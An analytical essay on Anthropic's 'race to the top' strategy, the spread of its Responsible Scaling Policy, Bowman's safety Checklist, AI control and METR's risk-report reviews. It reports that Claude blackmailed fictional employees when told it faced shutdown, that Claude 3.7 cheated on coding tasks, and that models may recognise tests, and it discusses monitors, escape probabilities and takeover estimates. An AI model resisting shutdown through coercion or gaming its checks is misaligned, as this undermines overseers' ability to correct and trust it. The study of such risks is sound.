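# Anthropic's "race to the top": can a careful AI lab set safety norms for the rest of the industry?

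## What is the "race to the top", and why does Anthropic want to lead?

"Race to the top" is Dario Amodei's term for competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, uses the idea to explain why the company builds advanced AI despite regarding it as dangerous. He contrasts this kind of competition with a "race to the bottom", in which companies rush out products and disregard the risks (Fortune, 2025).

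Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his co-founders at Anthropic. They expected AI systems to keep improving as developers used more computation and data. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had not felt that OpenAI's leadership was serious enough about building such systems well. Anthropic now works at the frontier, a term for both the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

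Two rival plans for making AI safe across the whole industry focus on different developers. One relies on a careful developer, a company willing to spend a lot of money and time making its AI safe, to raise other developers' safety standards through its example and lobbying. The other tries to invent safety measures cheap and easy enough for a laggard, a developer that is behind on safety (whatever its capabilities) and won't adopt anything harder or more expensive.

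Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, described such a laggard in January 2025, in a LessWrong post discussed under the heading *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*. At this "rushed unreasonable developer", ten employees worry about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue something other than what their developers intend. They have little influence and can introduce only measures that the company finds easier to tolerate than to fight, so the measures must cost little and give colleagues little extra work. A commenter citing experience at Google replied that almost every useful measure changes somebody's workflow.

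The two plans can support each other, since a technique that is expensive for a careful developer to work out may be cheap for others to copy. But the plans rest on different forecasts of how far companies under commercial pressure will respond to someone else's good example.

### The argument

Amodei's fullest statement of the case came in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a theory of change, which is an account of how an organisation expects its actions to produce the result it wants. Taken with his other essays, it comes down to four premises:

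1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The danger depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.
3. A careful company can change how other companies build.
4. It can change them more from the frontier than from behind it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that AI is inevitable. If one company holds back, others will develop it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. But he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

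He concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true, because Anthropic might do more harm by speeding up the field than good by its example.

In a November 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said it doesn't matter who wins the "race to the top" so long as companies copy one another's good practices. He does not use the phrase to mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, which would make everything depend on who finished first. When other companies copy Anthropic, it loses a selling point and has to find a new practice to lead with, but Amodei counts that as success.

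He also concedes that while a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead accelerates the field. In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. So the strategy doesn't strictly require Anthropic to lead, and the case for leading depends on the extra influence being worth the acceleration.

### How an example might spread

The simplest way for Anthropic to spread a safety technique is to publish it. Other companies can then adopt it if it suits them, without having to discover it themselves. One of Amodei's regular examples is Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes down a set of principles and an AI system judges a model's answers against them during training, reducing the need for human raters. He writes in January 2026 that other companies have adopted aspects of it, but doesn't say which companies or which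 aspects. When Fridman brought up OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, Amodei saw it as another example of the race to the top. The two approaches have a lot in common, but he offered no evidence that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, and he added that the Model Spec contained things Anthropic could learn from.

Recruitment puts pressure on other AI companies. When a researcher with several offers picks Anthropic because of some practice X, Amodei asks the new hire to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Those companies learn that they are losing recruits because they lack X. In Amodei's account, they "almost without fail" become much more interested in X once a few candidates have spoken up. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he thinks people underestimate it because it results from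 many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

For this to work, researchers must be scarce, care about safety, and be able to tell a real safety practice from an imitation. Amodei thinks they can tell the difference; he told Fridman that researchers look at substance. But a company can show interest in a practice without adopting it. It can hire a small team to work on it, mention the team to candidates, and give the team very few resources.

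Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers and the press, saying that a similar dynamic operates there "sometimes". No company wants to look like the irresponsible one. Customers will also pay for safety that is useful to them. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so an opaque model is hard to use. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people, so I expect their pressure on labs to be weakest for catastrophic risks, which matter most to the argument.

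Public risk analysis can be useful to competitors whether or not they admire Anthropic. The company publishes a "system card" with each model, often hundreds of pages long, describing what its tests found. In one laboratory experiment, when Claude was told that it faced shutdown, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. Anthropic publicised the result and ran the test on other major developers' models, which often did the same. Competitors can then watch for this behaviour in their own models, and outsiders can ask about it.

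For companies that none of this persuades, Anthropic looks to the law. It adopts a practice voluntarily, which shows that the practice is workable, and then asks legislatures to require it of everyone. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei sees such laws partly as a way to strengthen the race to the top. In the 2025 essay, he argued that compulsory disclosure would let companies learn from each other and show the public which of them behaved more responsibly. In a later policy framework, Anthropic asked for more, including tests for catastrophic risks, external evaluators and accountability to government.

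### The interpretability example

Amodei's most detailed example of other companies copying Anthropic is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic set up an early team under a co-founder, Chris Olah, and published its results, though the work had no commercial use for three or four years. In the 2024 interview, Amodei said other companies then took up interpretability, some because it inspired them and some because they feared looking less responsible. He also told an early version of the recruitment story, in which candidates told other employers that interpretability had drawn them to Anthropic, and interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

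This is an anecdote, and Amodei told it without naming a company, giving dates or team sizes, or quoting anyone at a rival. The order of events is also less clear than the story suggests. In his own 2025 essay, Amodei recalls that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings) first at Google and then at OpenAI. Two of Anthropic's main rivals were therefore doing this research before there was an Anthropic to copy. Anthropic can more plausibly claim to have turned the work toward language models and funded it through the years when it earned nothing.

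In the same essay, Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, so several years of Anthropic's example evidently had less effect than he wanted. He also appeals openly to competition, writing that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage and that competitors who don't like that should invest in it too.

### How the argument changed

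In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), an account of its strategy, Anthropic gives a scientific reason for working on frontier models. It argues that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require studying them. The document does not use the phrase "race to the top" and treats influence on other companies as a secondary aim. Anthropic hopes to spread safe training methods and to show developers that alignment research makes models more valuable.

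Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found this unpersuasive. He complained that the document didn't address Anthropic's incentives to accelerate or explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The race to the top is an answer to the second complaint, and Amodei was using that term for it by late 2024.

Anthropic was cautious about speed in its 2023 text. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also wrote that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. A critic whose case appears in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What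 could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic did not promise in the 2023 text to stay behind the frontier.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that even if the best companies have excellent practices, the worst can still endanger everyone, and that commercial competition will make it steadily harder to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. He thinks legislation is the only solution. He thus accepts much of the argument made by people who plan for laggards, but he would compel those companies to be safe rather than make safety easy for them to adopt.

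By June 2026, Amodei wanted much stronger laws (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had first asked only for disclosure because rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. The company had seen this happen with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. He now thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases.

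He also reports that Anthropic's peers have come to share positions it had advocated for years. The race to the top could explain this, but rivals may also have been responding to evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks. In the same passage, he attributes the new mood among policymakers to that model. A lab at the frontier can influence others by releasing alarming evidence, but this isn't the kind of influence the theory describes.

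*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, describes the aim as a "middle way" of showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and of making safety something on which companies compete. It adds pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He changed his mind partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. Anthropic took the first step alone by promising outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, which Amodei hoped would encourage a race to the top. The other steps need agreement among companies and among governments. The November sequel turns to legislation and sets out the theory of change and its central tension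 more openly than the earlier essays did.

### What would count against it

All four premises are empirical, though some are much easier to test than others.

The claim that others will build powerful AI anyway would look weaker if a leading company held back and no other company took its place, or if an agreement to slow down lasted. The one small test so far favours Amodei's view. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure it wanted to start a race, and OpenAI's ChatGPT started one regardless. That example covers a delay of only months, at a time when the product was cheap to build.

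The claim that AI's danger depends on how developers build it would be wrong if careful and careless companies ended up with about equally dangerous models. Anthropic described two ways this could happen. In its optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic's work matters much less. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job becomes to warn the world so that it stops building such AI. A race to the top in safety technique matters most between these two extremes.

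Evidence that a careful company changes how others build would have to show that rivals adopted its practices sooner or more fully than they otherwise would have, and that they keep them up even when that puts them at a disadvantage. Adopting a practice in name only would count against the claim. Amodei's strongest candidate for such a practice is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he says the other companies all followed with similar policies within a few months.

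A natural way to test whether leading adds influence is to compare what rivals copied before Anthropic led with what they have copied since. Amodei's favourite examples are interpretability, Constitutional AI and the scaling policy, and Anthropic started all three before Claude was a leading commercial product. That supports his footnote about influence from behind, but it also makes the case for leading harder to prove, because these examples did not require Anthropic to lead.

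## What must a careful lab achieve, and would it help a careless one?

In his essays, Amodei writes much more about why a careful developer might influence others than about the technical work it would have to finish. Sam Bowman (2024) tried to list that work in *The Checklist*. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic and drew heavily on discussions with colleagues, but he offered the list as his own best guess and wrote that most people at the company would disagree with at least a few major points.

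He starts from several assumptions but treats none of them as certain. "Transformative AI", a system that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in a world much like today's. Because those jobs include AI research, much more capable systems could follow within months or a few years. Careless deployment could be extremely destructive. Alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more capable.

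### The Checklist's three chapters

Bowman divides the work into chapters by how capable Anthropic's best models are, and links each chapter to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). ASLs are numbered tiers that tie a level of capability to required safeguards.

Most of the work falls in Chapter 1, preparation, which runs up to the early stages of ASL-4. Anthropic has to align models about as capable as human experts well enough to get useful research out of them. Bowman thinks some risk is tolerable at this stage because nobody will yet trust the models with the highest-stakes decisions and developers would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a catastrophe. He also wants monitoring and other safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Staff would build deliberately misaligned models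 to test whether they could get past these safeguards.

Much of the rest of Chapter 1 is about proving to outsiders that the work is good enough. From ASL-4 on, Anthropic would write a safety case, a report giving evidence that a system is safe under stated circumstances. Interpretability, stress tests and forecasts of dangerous capabilities would supply evidence for it. An internal team would attack the argument, and the board would decide whether to accept it. Anthropic also has to protect its models from theft, prepare for a pause that could threaten its finances, and turn early signs of danger into demonstrations that policymakers can understand. Bowman also includes helping governments strengthen society's defences and running a small programme on the welfare of AI systems.

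In Chapter 2, the models qualify as transformative and do much of the safety research themselves. Bowman calls this "making the AI systems do our homework". Before the chapter ends, people must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or a substitute that is nearly as hard, such as corrigibility, where a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Security has to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Testing has to be almost constant, largely automatic, and effective on models that may recognise that they are being tested.

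Chapter 3 lists no tasks. By that stage, models are broadly superhuman, and Bowman doubts that anyone could recover from a major error. Anthropic's main job, if it still has one, is to help hand the big decisions to institutions with the legitimacy and wisdom to make them.

The first goal on Bowman's safety list is to keep up on capabilities. In Chapter 1, he calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. If Anthropic ran short of computing power or missed an important new method, it would lose most of its chance to contribute. Under his plan, Anthropic needs frontier models to study and, later, to use as researchers. It also needs them to show that safety is commercially practical, which a safe company that is far behind can't do.

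### The LeCun Test

Bowman wants the RSP to set expectations for the whole industry, and he proposes a test of whether it is written well enough to do that. He calls it the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. In the hypothetical, another frontier developer adopts a copy of the RSP as binding policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. The RSP passes if outsiders could still expect that developer to behave safely or, failing that, to fail "in a very visible and accountable way". Bowman compares this to cybersecurity, where a company that expects no attacks still gets some real protection from following a common standard.

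Suppose a policy contained this rule:

> Before releasing a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the company will take appropriate steps to reduce the risk.

A sceptic could decide that no current model has dangerous capabilities, or that a sentence in the terms of service is an appropriate step. The company would then have complied, and nobody outside could show otherwise. A version with a better chance of passing might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

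> Before each release, an outside laboratory that the company does not choose will measure how much the model improves beginners' scores on a fixed set of biology tasks. If the improvement exceeds 20%, the company will not release the model until the same laboratory has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed. The laboratory will publish its results within 30 days and will report any refusal to cooperate.

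The sceptic no longer decides what counts as dangerous or as an adequate safeguard, and any breach of the rule would become public within a month. The company could still get around the rule by giving the laboratory a weaker model than the one it plans to release, or by changing the policy. In his comments on the Checklist, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic itself could amend its RSP with almost no consequences. He preferred promises about procedure, in which a company explains its tests in advance and tells the public whenever it departs from them.

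Bowman also warns that a policy can be too detailed as well as too vague, because rules written early may commit a company to expensive work on the wrong problem. Misalignment is especially hard to write rules for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Bowman expected something like this at ASL-4, which is why he switches there from fixed criteria to safety cases. But someone has to judge a safety case, and a sceptic judging his own would approve it. Bowman therefore thinks the RSP can hardly pass the test unless respected outside organisations judge the safety cases.

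Bowman's LeCun Test measures a careful developer's work by how useful it would be to a laggard, so his approach is close to that of people who design for laggards from the start. But he assumes that the sceptic's company has already adopted the policy and regards it as binding, and a real laggard might never adopt it.

### Objections to the plan

Greenblatt objected mainly to the plan's endpoint. As he read it, Anthropic would solve alignment perfectly and then hand matters over to the government, and Bowman had named no concrete research likely to produce a perfect solution. Greenblatt would stop at AI systems roughly as capable as top human experts and make them trustworthy enough that people could defer to them, even when people can't check their answers. Those systems would then work out what to do next. He would also use large amounts of AI labour to delay the need for far more capable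 systems by several years, for example by improving ways to verify international agreements.

Another commenter doubted that the US government could enforce a worldwide halt at that point, and asked why stopping there would matter so much more than never getting there. Greenblatt answered that people could probably use human-level systems while keeping the risk fairly low. He put the risk at around 25% even if developers made only a token effort, and thought systems much smarter than people would be far more dangerous. His plan therefore depends on governments, as Amodei's now does.

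Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Bowman's narrow use of "alignment" to mean developers' ability to steer their systems with confidence. Dai asked why anyone should expect developers, or governments able to coerce them, to steer in a good direction, when power or persuasion might corrupt them. He also thought Bowman had neglected philosophical mistakes. Bowman hopes that wise institutions will take over, but doesn't explain how they would become wise enough or how a developer could help, perhaps by making AI better at philosophy. Dai's objection is stronger once other companies copy the techniques, because a method that lets a careful developer steer its AI will work equally well for one with bad aims.

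Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, liked the LeCun Test but compared the three chapters to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes. These cartoon thieves have collecting underpants as their first step, a question mark as their second, and profit as their third. Mowshowitz agreed that carrying out Bowman's plan would leave the world in a vastly better position, but objected that it lists safety work to do well without explaining how to do it or why it would be enough.

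One reader replied that AI systems had already carried out some of the middle step by doing small pieces of alignment research. Another answered that such demonstrations wouldn't move people who doubt that methods proven on early systems will carry over to much more capable ones. It has since become much easier to believe that AI can do this kind of work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic who claims, in a list of Anthropic's recent conduct, that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The dispute over whether the methods will carry over hasn't changed. In the same piece, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think its approaches can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't.

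### Catching misalignment without understanding it

Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) supplies some of the missing method, but for a less ambitious goal. He now thinks it unlikely that researchers will understand alignment adequately before AI can automate much of AI research, and even less likely that they would know they had succeeded. So he proposes trial and error. Developers train a model with existing methods and examine it with about half a dozen largely independent checks, such as interpretability audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If a check turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

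Anthropic had done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed the problem.

Bowman admits that repeating the process can make the checks less reliable, since each round favours models that get past them. How worrying this is depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of misaligned models and always pass aligned ones. If 30% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, then a model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the chance is about 50%. A long run of failed attempts is a reason to suspect the second case. Bowman also expects the method to stop working on substantially superhuman systems, which might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of.

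The bumpers plan is easier for other companies to adopt than the Checklist, because most of its techniques already exist and Bowman wants developers to share what they learn from each failure. But a company following it must be willing to throw away expensive training when the evidence is ambiguous. Bowman writes that it is prudent for a developer to investigate a warning sign further when it has reason to think others aren't already taking much greater risks. Less careful competitors can therefore lower the standard that a careful developer sets for itself.

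### Designing for the laggard

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead. In his most cautious scenario, a company wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the AI is trying hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let companies keep to these limits. His next scenario has reasonable developers in a great rush, and the one after that has an unreasonable developer with ten employees who are worried about safety.

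He sometimes imagines those employees having 3% of the company's computing power. Commenters thought this generous. Ten researchers out of a thousand would be 1%, and one commenter put the likely figure at 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than other teams', but added that they could still do useful work with that much. Others worried that ten safety researchers picked at random might lack the political skill the job takes, or that the company might keep them away from the teams doing risky work or stop hiring people like them.

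Shlegeris therefore favours AI control, which is research on safeguards that hold even if the model is actively working against its developer. With many control techniques, one team can handle the complexity without changing much of anyone else's work. He also wants "exportable" research that outsiders can do on the employees' behalf. If the irresponsible company is ahead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research the leader can import over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are level, he thinks the ten employees should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for the common good to people elsewhere. He names Anthropic as a possible place to do exportable research.

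Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by their level of political will. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company is willing to use a lead of two to nine months for safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly indifferent company gets a limited share of its computing power, much as Shlegeris imagines. Plan E has even less political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, political will matters a great deal, and a careful company that increased it could do more good than one that only improved safety techniques. The argument for measures that need few resources is that they would still help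 if the company failed to increase political will.

### Which goals could a laggard adopt?

Shlegeris's two conditions, low cost and little disruption to colleagues, work fairly well for sorting the main goals on Bowman's list, although Bowman didn't write it for the ten employees.

| Goal in the Checklist | Cheap for a laggard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of emerging risks | Yes | Other companies can produce them |
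| Stronger defences in wider society | Yes | Governments and others do most of the work |
| Monitoring what models do | Mostly | One team can review records afterwards with little disruption |
| Better alignment training | Mostly, once someone publishes a method | It may also make the product better, but the training team has to agree |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Cheap to run | Acting on a bad result may delay a release |
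| Protecting models from theft by states | No | Researchers have to work under severe restrictions |
| Safety cases with outside judges | No | They need expert staff and give outsiders a say over releases |
| Readiness to pause | No | The company risks its revenue and its position |
| Aligning superhuman AI | Unknown | Nobody has a method to copy yet |

The less demanding goals mostly consist of knowledge and tools that a careless lab can copy, such as a monitoring method that Anthropic publishes. The more demanding goals, such as pausing development, mostly require sacrifices that each company has to make for itself. Other companies will meet those goals only if Anthropic's example makes them willing to or a law requires it.

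### How close is Anthropic to its own standard?

Anthropic has begun to publish something like the safety cases Bowman described. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned Anthropic models would contribute to a catastrophe. They called the document a risk report because it argues for the developer's own estimate of the risk, rather than arguing that the models meet a set level of safety. METR, an independent AI evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

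By August 2026 the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. It acknowledged that models might recognise its tests more often than it believed.

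METR's researchers again agreed with the rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, if the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and Bowman's plan requires Anthropic to keep building more capable models.

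Anthropic does better on the other half of the LeCun Test, which is whether a lab fails where people can see it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it did not have to reveal, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Mowshowitz also notes that it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An outside review by METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated AI research.

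But much of this openness is Anthropic's choice. It had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. A sceptical lab with the same terms could have prevented its own review from being published.

The terms for METR's next assessment allowed Anthropic to redact only non-public information and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information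 that could help other developers move faster. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't use it to check the conclusions.

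## Did rivals and governments copy the Responsible Scaling Policy?

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Amodei's strongest evidence that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. Anthropic published the first version, a set of if-then commitments, on September 19, 2023. If a model reached a specified dangerous capability, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place or delay its work until they were.

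### How the 2023 policy worked

One such capability was helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to test for it at least every three months, with a safety margin to get warning before a model became dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards from ASL-2 to ASL-3, which required much better protection against theft of the model and barriers that would hold when people tried to trick the model into giving weapons advice.

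If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard in time, it had to wait. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow the safety procedures.

This threshold became relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest model was low. It therefore switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the RSP.

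The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that the company had also made the policy easier to satisfy. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. On May 14, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through people tricking a public model than through theft.

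### What spread

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, said it had hoped in 2023 that other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or shape AI laws. It judged that this had largely happened, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

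| Document | Date | Framework | Thresholds | Duty to stop if safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Published | Yes | Yes, with an exception added in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Published | Yes | Partial: it could pause or take other measures |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish one | Each company sets its own | Yes, but voluntary |
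| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Goes to the regulator | Each company sets its own | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Compulsory, published | Each company sets its own | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Compulsory, published | Each company sets its own | No |

OpenAI's original framework was about as strict as Anthropic's. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and it had to stop developing a model whose remaining risk was "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its policy six months earlier. OpenAI may have copied the clause along with the rest of the policy, or both companies may have been reacting to the same competition.

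The companies that signed the Seoul commitments at an AI summit in South Korea agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but nobody could enforce the agreement.

The American laws are enforceable but require less. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But a company whose leaders dismiss the danger can write an undemanding framework, the weakness Bowman's LeCun Test is meant to expose. New York came closer to copying the pause. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban.

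The EU code goes furthest. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for "acceptable" but must justify them to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the code helps companies meet are binding.

It is now normal for AI companies to publish a framework and name thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. The duty to stop has spread much less, and companies that have adopted it usually decide for themselves whether it applies.

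### Did Anthropic cause it?

The order of events fits Anthropic's account, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. But METR was also promoting the idea. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop scaling policies and pitch them to companies. Rivals could have adopted the idea from METR without being influenced by Anthropic.

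Governments also pushed companies to adopt such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including those on "responsible capability scaling". By late October, only five weeks after Anthropic published the RSP, OpenAI had announced that it was developing a similar policy. The Seoul commitments then set a deadline, the February 2025 summit in Paris, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks that month. The government deadline explains that timing much better than competition for recruits does.

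Anthropic still deserves some of the credit, because officials could point to a policy already in use at a company when they wrote the Seoul text. Most likely, METR and Anthropic supplied the template and governments got most of the industry to adopt it. Stronger evidence for the race to the top would come from inside a rival, such as a record of executives approving a safeguard because job candidates kept choosing Anthropic, but no such record is public.

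Anthropic also says that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. This is better evidence than the frameworks, since classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers. But a company with its own threshold for biological risk had a reason to build them even without Anthropic's example.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and ended the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

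Anthropic begins its longer explanation with what had worked: the RSP had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and both rivals and legislators had taken up the idea of a framework.

The plan to use thresholds as alarms had failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

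Governments had moved slowly, and the next safeguards looked unachievable. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky also argues that staff are under pressure to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has might halt the company. He thinks people will assess risk more honestly when an unfavorable finding doesn't automatically trigger severe consequences.

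In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Like people who design safety measures for laggards, it was now planning for rivals that would not follow its example.

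### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological weapon, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that might help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it plans to extend protections of the same strength to more uses, but recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

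Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. Karnofsky thinks goals like this motivate a company better than impossible ones. This approach also lets the company choose goals it expects to meet.

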